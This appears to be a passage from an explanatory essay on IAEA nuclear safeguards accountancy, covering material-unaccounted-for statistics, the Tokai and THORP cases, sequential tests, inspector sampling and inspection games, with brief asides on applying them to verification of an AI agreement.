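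The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the powder and analyze it chemically. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, disclosed the discrepancy in 1994. The company then spent $100 million shutting down the plant, recovering the powder and replacing old gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, though not below 8 kg.

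Most of the missing plutonium had therefore been inside the plant all along. The accounts correctly showed that 69 kg was not in its recorded location, but they could not show whether it had left the building. Finding out required shutting down the plant, and even then the remaining gap was about as large as the amount inspectors are supposed to detect.

Tokai had a similar problem with scrap from decades of work on MOX fuel. In the mid-1990s the press reported that the scrap contained between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium. Moisture and other impurities disturbed the neutron measurements, leaving uncertainties of 10 to 50 percent on heavily contaminated material, compared with an international standard of 4 percent. Even at 10 percent, σ on 150 kg would be 15 kg. By the 3.29σ rule, a loss would then have to reach 49 kg, about six significant quantities, for a 95 percent chance of detection.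 In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme under which PNC would make the scrap uniform enough to sample and analyze.

### Miller's critique

Miller set out the general problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is about 0.1 percent of what a plant like Rokkasho handles in a year, while the error in such a plant's material balance was typically about 1 percent. No one could therefore say with high confidence whether an 8 kg shortfall was theft or measurement error. Plutonium in waste, such as chopped-up fuel tubes, added to the uncertainty because instruments measured it poorly and it kept accumulating.

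Miller thought it reasonable to treat the IAEA's goals as performance criteria, though the agency could have called them aspirations, because the credibility of international safeguards depended on them and because national accounting systems strict enough to meet them would also deter theft by a plant's own employees. Miller acknowledged that the verdict could change if operators reduced measurement errors in the process area and in waste, or closed their material accounts far more often.

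Lyman returned to the argument in 2005 and, with Kuperman and colleagues, again in 2014, concluding both times that little had improved. Both papers cite the IAEA's expected uncertainty for a reprocessing plant, which was 1 percent in 2001, the same as in 1990. This is weak evidence, because an unchanged standard does not show unchanged performance, particularly when the agency had already once decided not to tighten its goal as instruments improved. But the conclusion still holds. At a σ of 27 kg, inspectors would detect the loss of 8 kg only 9 percent of the time. Johnson, of the IAEA's Rokkasho project, acknowledged in 2006 that an overall uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 percent would not bring that plant close to the goal.

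The two papers add a record of discrepancies at other plants, and Lyman's also questions the guidelines themselves. Lyman argued that safeguards could accept more false alarms in exchange for security, as people did at airports after the attacks of September 2001. This is not feasible for a large plant with one balance a year. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95 percent probability when σ is 80 kg, inspectors would have to investigate unless the books showed a gain of at least 124 kg, so they would investigate in 94 percent of years when no material was diverted. Kuperman and colleagues also warn that operators who face too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

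Lovett agreed that safeguards for reprocessing were ineffective in 1990, but thought the obstacles were now mostly political. Each year the agency's inspectors revised their working criteria to fit their resources. When budgets fell, they loosened the definition of effective inspection, so the agency could still report each year that safeguards were effective. Lovett also objected that inspectors searched for false entries as small as 8 kg in accounts whose honest errors were far larger. Lovett proposed combining more frequent balances with better statistical tests, which might make the 8 kg goal achievable.

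### Seals, cameras and the state as a whole

The reply to Miller is that the IAEA does not rely on accountancy alone. Nuclear Engineering International describes accountancy as the agency's basic verification measure, with containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". Some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of plutonium solution to reveal unauthorized withdrawals, and cameras to monitor spent fuel on its way to the chopping machinery. Johnson also concluded from the 80 kg uncertainty at Rokkasho that the agency needed additional measures there, many of which it could carry out through inspections at short notice and at random times.

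These measures would have to provide nearly all the detection. Suppose the aim is a 90 percent chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg, and accountancy has a 6 percent chance of detecting it. If the two kinds of detection are independent, the seals, cameras and inspections must reach about 89 percent alone. That may be possible at a sealed tank with one outlet, but it is harder in the middle of a reprocessing plant. Kuperman and colleagues note that the tangle of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks there leaves many parts that neither cameras nor seals can cover. They call such measures useful but no substitute for better accounts.

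Another part of the reply is that a government that diverts plutonium still has to turn it into a weapon somewhere else, and inspectors may discover that work even if they miss the diversion. On this reasoning, the IAEA can reduce some of its checks at declared plants once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Kuperman and colleagues object that this requires high confidence in finding every hidden plant, and that a state could send the material to a second country for processing. Lyman adds that the IAEA's own director of safeguards had conceded that the agency's wider powers could not ensure that it would discover all undeclared activities. The argument also helps little against a terrorist group that wants material for one or two crude weapons and needs no national programme. It is strongest against a government that wants an arsenal, which must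 take more material and hide more work. Accountancy also contributes more in that case, because the chance of an alarm rises with the amount taken.

The reply therefore accepts Miller's technical point and disputes only its importance. Accountancy at a large plant limits how much material can disappear in a year without triggering an alarm, but that limit is enough for many bombs. Confidence that smaller amounts haven't gone missing has to come from other sources.

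### When a balance fails

A MUF above the threshold starts an inquiry. Under the process described in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, evaluators check whether measurement error explains the figure, look for trends over several balance periods and compare the plant's σMUF with international standards. If the MUF is statistically significant, they classify it as a possible anomaly, meaning a condition that might result from diversion or might prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. If they then look for an innocent explanation and find none, the agency may determine that declared material is unaccountably missing.

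The agency usually reports the results of an inspection to the state within 60 days, including any discrepancies and whether the parties have resolved them. It later sends a statement of the MUF for the whole balance period. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can consult it about a special inspection, which may give inspectors access to places and information that routine inspections don't cover. The director general also reports findings to the IAEA's Board of Governors each year.

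For domestic regulators, a gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Statistical evaluation of material unaccounted for* (1974), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a rule under which certain plants had to report any MUF that exceeded both its statistical limit of error and a specified quantity, give the probable reasons for it, and say what they were doing about it.

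Reports have deadlines, but finding the cause of a discrepancy can take years. Lyman accuses the IAEA of letting some unresolved discrepancies last for years or even decades because it is reluctant to treat them as violations. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, has had similar delays. In 2002 it found what it called an unacceptable MUF at a MOX plant in Cadarache, France, and took about two years to accept the operator's explanation. The operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes when production ended, but by October 2009 workers dismantling the plant had collected 22 kg and expected as much as 39 kg.

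A discrepancy can also matter for reasons other than its size. In 2011, IAEA inspectors at a laboratory in Iran found a 19.8 kg difference between what the operator had declared and what they measured, in natural uranium metal and waste from old conversion experiments. Kuperman and colleagues cite the case as a suspected diversion, and by early 2013 the agency had reduced the discrepancy but not fully resolved it. The amount was far too small to supply a bomb, since the significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, about 500 times as much. But it could still have pointed to experiments that Iran had not reported.

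## How often the books are closed

Less plutonium passes through a plant in a month than in a year, so closing the books monthly makes σMUF smaller and a loss of a given size easier to detect. Whether this helps inspectors depends on how quickly someone takes the material.

The IAEA's deadlines for detection also depend on this. For separated plutonium, Kuperman and colleagues give deadlines of one month after an abrupt diversion, in which someone takes the material all at once, and one year after the start of a protracted diversion, in which someone takes small amounts over time. An AI agreement would need its own deadlines, based on how fast a developer could train a prohibited model.

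Conventional inventories are too slow for the one-month deadline at a large plant. Each one takes about a week, because staff have to prepare, clean out the equipment, measure the contents and resolve discrepancies. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could reveal the abrupt loss of one significant quantity, but they would leave a large plant no time to process fuel. Most plants therefore take one inventory a year. THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, took one at least every six months (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006, *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*).

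### One yearly balance or twelve monthly ones

Suppose the error in a plant's monthly balances is entirely random, independent from month to month, and has a σ of 4 kg. The variances add up to 12 × 4² = 192 over a year, so the yearly σ is 13.9 kg. Inspectors will accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per year, whichever schedule they use.

With one yearly balance, the threshold is 1.645σ, or 22.8 kg. With twelve monthly tests, there are twelve chances of a false alarm, so each test has to be stricter to keep the yearly false alarm probability at 5 percent. If each test has a false alarm probability of α, then 1 − (1 − α)¹² must equal 0.05. This makes α about 0.43 percent, and the monthly threshold is 2.63 times the σ of a monthly balance, or 10.5 kg.

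| Loss | Chance of detection, yearly balance | Chance of detection, twelve monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 45.6 kg, spread evenly over the year | 95% | 43% |
| 20 kg, all in one month | 42% | 99% |

The evenly spread loss is 3.8 kg a month, less than one monthly σ, and each monthly test has less than a 5 percent chance of revealing it. Over the year the loss grows twelvefold while the random error grows only by √12, about 3.5, so the yearly balance is far more sensitive to it. Monthly tests are better at detecting the single theft of 20 kg, which is five times the monthly σ but only 1.4 times the yearly one. They would also reveal a January theft at the end of January, rather than in December at the earliest.

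### The Avenhaus-Jaech result

According to Sandia National Laboratories' summary of a result from *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981), the best test for a protracted loss whose pattern is unknown, at a given false alarm probability, adds up all the monthly MUFs. This is the same as drawing up one balance for the year. Weighted averages of the monthly figures and combinations of separate monthly tests do worse.

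"Unknown pattern" here means that inspectors have to prepare for the pattern that is hardest to detect. Suppose first that they somehow knew that the thief would take μ₁ kg in January, μ₂ in February and so on. The most powerful test would then give more weight to the months with larger losses. With independent errors of equal size, it would achieve:

detection probability = Φ(√(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₁₂²)/σ − 1.645)

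A thief who wants a total of M kg minimizes the sum of squares by taking M/12 each month. The expression then becomes Φ(M/(√12 × σ) − 1.645), which is the formula for the yearly balance, since √12 × σ is the yearly σ. Even inspectors who knew this plan could not do better than the yearly balance. The yearly balance has the same chance of detecting M kg however the thief spreads it, so it guarantees a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft of 45.6 kg, and no other test can guarantee more. Some tests do better against particular patterns, as the monthly tests do against the single theft of 20 kg.

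When the errors differ in size or are correlated, the hardest pattern to detect is an uneven one. Shoman describes it as a loss in each period proportional to the sum of that period's row in the covariance matrix, which shows how the errors in all the balances vary together. A thief following this pattern takes the most in the months that contribute most to the year's uncertainty.

Real monthly balances have another disadvantage that the example leaves out. January's closing inventory is also February's opening inventory. If the operator overestimates it by 5 kg, January's MUF is 5 kg too low and February's is 5 kg too high. The error cancels in the yearly total but distorts both monthly tests.

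Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random error. Tom Burr and Michael Hamada later found that systematic error does not change their conclusion. At the hypothetical plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, σ would be about 80 kg for the year but only 7 kg for a month, which is less than a significant quantity. But nearly all of that 7 kg comes from the same two biases, which recur every month. A thief who removed 6 kg a month would take 72 kg in a year, and each month's loss would look like an ordinary calibration bias.

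The same result applies to dividing a plant into smaller material balance areas. Inspectors can better tell where a loss occurred, but they are no more likely to detect a loss spread across several areas. Since the argument is purely statistical, it should also hold for an AI agreement with a separate computing account for each data center. Separate accounts would help to locate a large discrepancy, but would not make it easier to detect small discrepancies at every site.

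When the books are closed once a year, a thief can lower the chance of detection by taking half a significant quantity in each of two years, as Burr and colleagues point out. At the small plant with a yearly σ of 2.4 kg, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would fall from 95 percent to about 76 percent, counting both balances, if the thief took 4 kg in each year. The theft need not take more than a year, since one that runs from July to June falls into two calendar years.

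Lengthening the period would help with that problem but delay every result. The conference paper *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states more generally that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely, so analysts have to compare procedures numerically for selected patterns of loss.

### Near-real-time accountancy

Near-real-time accountancy means drawing up frequent balances while the plant keeps running. In *Near Real Time Material Accountancy*, Sellinschegg, Ikawa and colleagues (1983) identified its two elements as frequent measurements of the material inside the process and statistical tests on the resulting series of balances. At most reprocessing plants, the bulk of this material is in buffer tanks, where instruments can measure it. The plutonium in the solvent extraction equipment, which separates it from uranium and waste, did not appear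 to be directly measurable.

Measurement uncertainty limits what the method can achieve. Kuperman and colleagues report a total uncertainty of 6 percent for a system that measures fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium at Japan's Rokkasho plant. On 100 kg of plutonium, that is 6 kg, nearly as much as the hypothetical plant's entire monthly σ of 7 kg, which was calculated ignoring inventories.

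Burr and colleagues conclude that frequent balances are much more likely to detect a loss that occurs in a single day and slightly less likely to detect one spread over a year. They say the method is generally accepted as worthwhile despite this drawback. Jones, who worked for THORP's operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), went further in *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*. He called the method "vastly superior" to conventional accountancy, including for the control of protracted losses and measurement biases. His claim is compatible with the Avenhaus-Jaech result if "control" means finding and correcting a bias before it has affected a whole year's accounts, but it does not follow that monthly tests are better at detecting a slow theft.

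Inspectors can also use both schedules. In the example with a monthly σ of 4 kg, they could allow a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm for the yearly balance and another 2.5 percent for the twelve monthly tests together. The yearly balance would still detect the evenly spread loss of 45.6 kg about 91 percent of the time, and the monthly tests would detect the 20 kg theft about 98 percent of the time. Covering both kinds of loss therefore lowers each detection rate by only a few percentage points, and the instruments and staff it requires are the larger burden.

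### Tests for a series of balances

The monthly tests above treat each balance separately. Sequential tests also use the earlier balances, and statisticians have designed several for different patterns of loss.

**Cumulative MUF** is the running total of the balances:

CUMUFᵢ = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFᵢ

At the end of the year, the running total equals the yearly balance, so it is the best statistic against the loss pattern that is hardest to detect. It is also good at revealing losses early in the series, before much error has accumulated. With a monthly σ of 4 kg, a theft of 20 kg is five standard deviations of the total in January but only 1.4 in December, when the total contains twelve months of error.

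**Standardized innovations**, which safeguards analysts call SITMUF, measure how far each balance departs from what the earlier ones would lead them to expect:

SITMUFᵢ = (MUFᵢ − expected MUFᵢ, given MUF₁ to MUFᵢ₋₁) / σ of that difference

When nothing is missing, the resulting values are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Alarm thresholds then depend only on the number of balances, not on the details of the plant. Analysts usually calculate the whole series at once by factoring the covariance matrix, a method Richard Picard introduced in the 1980s.

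The advantage is greatest when most of the error is systematic. At the 8,000 kg plant, again ignoring inventories, the σ of the difference is 7 kg in the first month, 3.2 kg in the second and 2.4 kg in the twelfth, because inspectors learn more about the plant's biases from each balance. An abrupt theft of 8 kg in December would shift the difference by 3.3 standard deviations. With a threshold of 2.63 standard deviations, inspectors would have about a 75 percent chance of detecting it, compared with 6 percent from the yearly balance.

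But the method cannot distinguish a constant bias from steady theft. If someone took 7 kg every month from January onward, the expected MUF would rise to include the theft, and by December the 7 kg would add less than 0.1 kg to the difference.

**Page's test** keeps a score that rises with apparent losses and never falls below zero:

Pᵢ = max(Pᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k, 0)

Here yᵢ is the latest balance in standard deviations, or its SITMUF value, and k is an allowance that the analyst subtracts each time. The test raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and the values 0.3, −0.9, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.6, the score is 0, 0, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8 and then 2.9. No single value is alarming, but the score climbs because the last four all exceed k. The apparent gain in the second month would offset later losses in a cumulative total, but it does not do so here.

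Analysts usually set k to half the loss per period they most want to detect, in standard deviations, and find h by simulating the plant without any theft. A small k with a large h suits protracted losses, and the reverse suits abrupt ones. Burr and colleagues suggest running one test of each kind. According to Shoman, papers from the late 1980s onward found that Page's test on SITMUF values performs well across many patterns of loss. For some patterns, however, tests on the original MUF values detect more.

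### The leak at THORP

In 2005, events at THORP were an unplanned test of how quickly accountancy reveals a large loss. Foulkes explained in *Production and Verification of Materials Measurement Data for Near Real Time Accountancy* that BNFL had adopted near-real-time accountancy there because the process held so much plutonium. BNFL and Euratom had jointly described the system as fully operational in 2001.

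On 20 April 2005, after a camera inspection, staff found about 83 cubic metres of dissolved spent fuel on the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. A feed pipe to a measuring tank had broken because of metal fatigue. Kuperman and colleagues put the plutonium in the liquid at 190 kg. The British safety regulator put it at around 160 kg, according to *Culture clubbed* in Nuclear Engineering International. Either amount is at least 20 significant quantities. The leak had begun before 28 August 2004, so it had gone unnoticed for about eight months. All the liquid stayed in the cell, and the operator recovered it.

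THORP's staff first measured the plutonium in dissolved fuel in this tank and compared the result with a calculation from reactor records. The gap between the two is the same kind of shipper-receiver difference that reached 206 kg at Tokai. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it normally stayed within 0.45 percent. For a batch of fuel processed in July and August 2004 it was 0.59 percent, and the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) notes that this did not worry the safeguards staff. If 0.45 percent represents two standard deviations, measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss this large in fewer than one in 200 batches. That would have justified an inquiry, but not the conclusion that fuel was leaking.

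The plant processed the next batch from 9 September to 29 January, and the leak worsened sharply on 15 January. On 17 March, accountancy staff found a difference of 3 percent, nearly seven times the normal limit, and an independent check confirmed it. They still suspected a calculation error, partly because preliminary figures for the following batch looked normal. Final results on 13 and 14 April showed differences of 3.9 and 9 percent. A weekend camera inspection was requested on 15 April, but operations managers did not know why and postponed it until the next week.

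At least 200 days passed between the start of the leak and the 3 percent result, and another 34 between that result and the discovery. More frequent balances could have shortened only the first delay. The second alone exceeded the one-month deadline, and statistics had little to do with it. A difference of 3 percent was far too large to be measurement error. But the test is valid only if the data contain no mistakes, so staff who thought a leak impossible could blame errors in the paperwork. Every employee interviewed for the company's inquiry had believed that a leak could not explain losses on this scale.

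The accounts still revealed the leak before the plant's other safeguards did. The gauge that should have shown liquid on the cell floor was stuck. Samples from the floor drains contained uranium in August, November and February, and nobody acted on them. The laboratory faxed the August result because a computer link was down, and nobody entered it into the plant's system until around the time of the discovery. These failures weaken the argument that other measures can make up for imprecise accounts, at least where nobody maintains the instruments or reads the results.

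BNFL's inquiry said that the accountancy system was not designed to track material "on a more real time basis". Kuperman and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with the company's 2001 statement, which they concluded was exaggerated. The location of the leak is another possible explanation. According to Burrows and colleagues, the liquid escaped before reaching the tank whose measurements were the basis for the accounts in the rest of the plant. Frequent balances that started from those measurements would never have included the missing plutonium. Euratom's inspectors, who had access to the operator's accounts and the same one-month goal, did not detect the loss either.

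The plant had data that could have revealed the leak. Its control system recorded how much liquid left the previous tank and how much arrived, and the gap between the two volumes grew. Operators did not routinely check these records, although Burrows and colleagues think the gap would have become noticeable only shortly before the leak showed up in the accounts. Burr and colleagues describe methods for adding such process data to the tests on material balances. These methods have a high chance of detecting abrupt losses and losses by routes that analysts have specified in advance. They are harder for international inspectors to use, because the data come from the operator and there is not yet an established way to authenticate them.

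## Checking books that may have been falsified

The tests described so far treat the operator's figures as honest measurements, but an operator who removes plutonium can also falsify the figures. If a store should hold 500 kg, the operator can take 8 kg and still record 500 kg at the next inventory. The MUF is then zero, so no test of the MUF will reveal the loss.

Inspectors therefore remeasure some of the material themselves. They divide the material into strata, or groups of similar items such as drums of plutonium oxide, and pick items at random from each. The IAEA evaluates a material balance using both the plant's MUF and the paired plant and inspector measurements of these items (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016, *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*).

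### The D statistic and MUF − D

For a stratum of N items, the D statistic scales up the average disagreement between the two parties:

D = N × average of (operator's value − inspector's value)

If inspectors measure 50 of 500 drums and find an average of 16 g less per drum than the operator declared, D is 500 × 0.016 kg, or 8 kg. To get D for the whole plant, they add the D values for opening inventory and receipts and subtract those for shipments and ending inventory. The MUF uses the same signs, so a negative D means the operator's figures make the MUF too low.

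MUF − D is the inspectors' own estimate of the MUF. A false entry changes MUF and D by the same amount, so it cancels in the subtraction. The IAEA's statistical manual illustrates this with a plant that starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800. It should have 700 left, but someone has taken 100. The example ignores measurement error and assumes that inspectors check every item.

| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
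|---|---|---|---|
| The true ending inventory, 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| An ending inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| An ending inventory of 630 and shipments of 820 | 50 | −50 | 100 |

In practice, MUF − D also contains the inspectors' measurement errors and the uncertainty from checking only a sample. For a model MOX fuel plant in the manual, the standard deviation is 3.3 kg of plutonium for MUF and 4.6 kg for MUF − D. By the 3.29σ rule, a loss would have to reach about 15 kg to have a 95 percent chance of being detected with MUF − D. Using MUF − D to guard against false entries therefore makes the test less sensitive to a loss that the operator has not tried to hide.

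### Where a diverter can hide a loss

An operator or state that secretly removes material (a diverter) cannot keep the loss out of both the MUF and D. If the diverter records the remaining material accurately, the loss appears in the MUF, and the diverter hopes that σMUF is large enough to hide it. If the diverter overstates what is in the drums, the MUF looks normal but the loss appears in D, where inspectors may find it by remeasuring.

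The diverter can also falsify a shipment. Suppose a plant records sending 100 kg to a customer but sends only 92 kg. If inspectors did not measure the shipment, both MUF and D at the plant are zero. An honest customer measures 92 kg, and the missing 8 kg appears as a shipper-receiver difference. If the customer is an accomplice and records 100 kg, the shortage moves into the customer's accounts, where it must either appear as MUF or be hidden by a false entry.

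A diverter can split the loss among these places, but reducing it in one increases it in another. This trade-off exists only if inspectors can check every kind of entry. In its glossary, the IAEA warns of "MUF tuners", entries such as discards, transfers to waste and corrections that an operator can use to set the MUF to any value if nobody verifies them. A plant could record 8 kg of stolen plutonium as waste. At Tokai's reprocessing plant, where Japan attributed 106 kg of the shortfall to liquid waste, such an entry would have been hard to disprove by measurement.

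### How many drums to remeasure

Suppose a stratum contains N drums, of which the diverter has emptied d, and inspectors check n at random. The chance that the first emptied drum is outside the sample is (N − n)/N. If it is, the chance that the second is also outside is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. When d is small, each of these fractions is close to 1 − n/N. The chance of missing all d drums, called β, is therefore:

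β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

Solving for n gives the IAEA's basic formula for sample size:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 500 drums hold 1 kg of plutonium each, a diverter who wants a significant quantity must empty eight of them. For a 5 percent chance of missing all eight, β^(1/d) is 0.05^(1/8), or 0.6877, and the sample size n is 500 × 0.3123, which rounds up to 157 drums. The exact chance of missing all eight with that sample is 4.8 percent, so the approximation is slightly conservative.

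The IAEA commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 percent. The table adds 95 percent and certainty.

| Chance of finding at least one of eight emptied drums | Drums to check out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 42 |
| 90% | 126 |
| 95% | 157 |
| 100% | 493 |

The sample size depends mainly on the total amount of plutonium in the stratum, and much less on the number of drums. If the same 500 kg were in 5,000 drums of 0.1 kg, the diverter would have to empty 80, and inspectors would need to check 184 drums, only 27 more than before. But 5,000 drums of 1 kg each would require 1,562 checks, because eight empty drums are much harder to find among 5,000. A verifier could use the same formula to sample AI chips or their logs.

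The formula assumes that every drum holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* points out that contents vary, and considers a diverter who empties as few items as possible. If six of the 500 drums held 1.35 kg each, the diverter could take 8.1 kg by emptying only those six. A sample of 157 drums would then miss all six about 10 percent of the time, twice the intended rate.

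### Gross, partial and bias defects

A diverter can leave some of the material in each drum. The IAEA calls a discrepancy a gross defect if all or most of the declared material is missing, a partial defect if a substantial part remains, and a bias defect if only a small fraction is missing. Smaller defects require more accurate instruments to detect, but the diverter must falsify more items to collect the same total, so inspectors can check fewer items.

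Inspectors can detect gross defects with a quick test, such as tipping a container to judge its weight or checking for radiation with a handheld detector. For spent reactor fuel under water, they use viewers that show the blue Cerenkov light it produces. The IAEA has approved two such viewers for gross defects (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019, *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*). For partial defects in spent fuel, a gamma-ray scanner can image a cross-section of an assembly and reveal a single missing fuel pin. Detecting bias defects usually requires precise weighing and chemical analysis of a sample.

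The IAEA's manual suggests a cautious planning rule, which is to assume that an instrument misses any shortfall smaller than four times its standard error. A quick test with a 5 percent error would then miss anything below 20 percent. A diverter who knew this could take just under 0.2 kg from each of about 40 drums. A neutron counter with an error of about 1.1 percent, in line with the IAEA's target values for cans of plutonium oxide, would find such defects but might miss anything below about 4.5 percent. Applying the sample formula at each level gives the following plan for the 500 drums:

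| Defect | What the diverter does | Instrument | Drums to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Empties 8 drums | Quick test, 5% error | 157 |
| Partial | Takes 0.2 kg from each of 40 drums | Neutron counter | 37 |
| Bias | Takes 45 g from each of 178 drums | Weighing and laboratory analysis | 9 |

The slow and expensive laboratory analysis is therefore necessary for only nine drums.

The diverter could go further and take 16 g from all 500 drums. That is 1.6 percent of each drum, or about 1.4 standard errors of the neutron counter, so no single drum would look suspicious, but the average would. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* explains that D is better than item-by-item tests at revealing bias defects. If the neutron counter's systematic error is 0.5 percent and the operator's honest errors are negligible, measuring 37 drums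 gives D a standard deviation of about 2.6 kg. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, inspectors would then have a 92 percent chance of detecting the loss.

Systematic error limits this method at larger stores. If a store has 5,000 drums holding 1 kg each, the diverter can take 8 kg by removing only 1.6 g from every drum. Even a systematic error of 0.15 percent in the inspectors' measurements would add up to 7.5 kg over the whole store. They would then have at most a 28 percent chance of detecting the loss, however many drums they measured.

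Averages are also a poor way to find empty drums. If eight of 500 are empty, inspectors who measure 37 have a 54 percent chance of missing all eight, in which case D is zero. If they find one, D is 13.5 kg. The results do not follow a bell curve around 8 kg. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that estimates of detection probability can be "far too optimistic" if they assume a normal distribution and use the standard deviation for honest data. Inspectors therefore need both the item-by-item tests and the average.

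### Inspection as a game

In ordinary quality control, a factory can check every tenth item because the inspection plan does not affect where defects occur. But a nuclear operator who wanted to divert material and knew that inspectors would check every tenth drum would take it from the others. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this as a problem in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, because the inspected party can manipulate the data strategically.

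Inspectors can announce their plan in advance, including the sample sizes and alarm thresholds, as long as the operator cannot predict which items they will choose. The operator must also commit to its figures before learning which items those are. At some fuel plants, operators submit declarations to an electronic "mailbox" almost in real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to check them.

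Whether an operator will cheat depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Let complying be worth zero to the operator, an undetected diversion b, and a detected one −c. If the detection probability is p, diversion is worth (1 − p)b − pc on average. This is zero or less, so that diversion does not pay, when:

p ≥ b/(b + c)

If the operator would lose four times as much from detection as it would gain from success, p need only be 20 percent, and checking 14 of the 500 drums is enough. If it would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from detection, p must be 90 percent, which requires checking 126 drums.

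Suppose each inspection always detects a diversion and costs the inspector 1 unit, and that detecting a diversion is worth 20 units more to the inspector than missing it. Compared with complying, the operator gains 1 unit from an undetected diversion and loses 4 if caught. If the operator always complied, the inspector would have no reason to inspect, but without inspections the operator would divert. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, both act at random. The inspector inspects 20 percent of the time, which makes complying and diverting equally attractive to the operator. The operator diverts 5 percent of the time, which makes the expected benefit of an inspection (5 percent of 20 units) equal to its cost.

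The inspector can do better by making a binding announcement that it will inspect slightly more than 20 percent of the time. Complying is then the operator's best response, so the diversions stop with almost no extra inspection. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Avenhaus and Okada (*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, 1992) find that, under reasonable assumptions, this commitment leads the inspected party to comply even when false alarms are possible.

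These results depend on payoffs that nobody can measure, and they assume that the operator believes the announcement and would rather comply than be caught. The IAEA does not control the penalty. A government that urgently wants a weapon may accept being caught if detection comes too late to stop the work. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) therefore gives the inspector a second aim if deterrence fails, to detect the violation as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

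The IAEA's manual avoids estimating payoffs by assuming that someone will divert a given amount. The diverter chooses the method that is hardest to detect, and inspectors choose the plan that gives them the best chance of detecting it in that worst case. For two strata at a model uranium plant, this approach gives samples of 479 and 477 items, compared with 470 and 475 from the simple formula. The results are close, so inspectors can use the formula without knowing the diverter's motives.

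Spreading a theft over several strata does not help the diverter if inspectors use the same β in each. If β is 5 percent, taking 3 kg from one stratum and 5 kg from another gives a chance of 0.05^(3/8) × 0.05^(5/8) of escaping both checks, which is still 5 percent. But a single stratum with a higher β can make detection much less likely. In the manual's example, a diverter hides 60 percent of the target amount in falsified items. The detection probability is 83 percent if β is 5 percent in every stratum, but 34 percent if the diverter can use a stratum where β is 50 percent.

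The diverter can also combine false entries with an unexplained loss. At the model uranium plant, the best way to divert 1,500 kg of uranium is to hide 1,050 kg in falsified items and leave 450 kg in the MUF. Inspectors who check items and test MUF − D would detect this diversion 93 percent of the time. If they tested MUF and D separately, the diverter could lower the detection probability to about 90 percent by choosing a different split.

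At the model MOX plant, where the target is 8 kg of plutonium, the diverter does best by leaving the entire loss in the MUF, where the detection probability is only 41 percent. Inspectors could let β for falsified items rise from 20 to 34 percent without lowering this probability, because the diverter would still prefer the MUF. Checking more drums would not raise the worst-case detection probability unless the accounts also became more accurate.

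### Keeping verified items verified

A measurement shows what was in a drum on the day of the inspection. The operator could empty it the next day, or move a full drum to another room so that inspectors count it twice. Inspectors could also count the same material at two plants if one lends it to the other, so the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at the same time. Seals and cameras give inspectors evidence that an item has not changed since they checked it, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge.

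The IAEA uses two types of seal. A passive seal has no electronics and can be used only once. It closes a loop of metal wire or optical fibre and has a unique number and distinctive markings that help inspectors tell whether it has been replaced. An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop and records each time someone opens or closes it. Inspectors also have to examine the loop and the container, because someone could cut into the container and leave the seal intact.

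Seals reduce the work of later inspections. If inspectors have sealed all 500 drums, they can check 157 seals the next year instead of measuring 157 drums. If someone has opened eight of the drums, inspectors have the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. However, checking seals will not reveal earlier mistakes, such as a drum that was already empty when inspectors sealed it.

Inspectors can use the time they save to measure drums they have not yet checked. If they measure another 157 in the second year, they will have verified 314 of the 500. If eight drums were emptied before the first visit, the chance that inspectors have measured none of them falls from about 5 percent to 0.03 percent.

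Cameras and seals matter most where inspectors cannot measure the finished item accurately. In *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981) modelled plants making 200 to 600 tonnes of uranium fuel a year. They concluded that enough quick tests could find gross defects at any stage. But once workers had loaded the fuel pellets into rods, inspectors probably could not detect partial or bias defects without further measures such as surveillance. Inspectors would have to measure the pellets before loading and then watch the rods.

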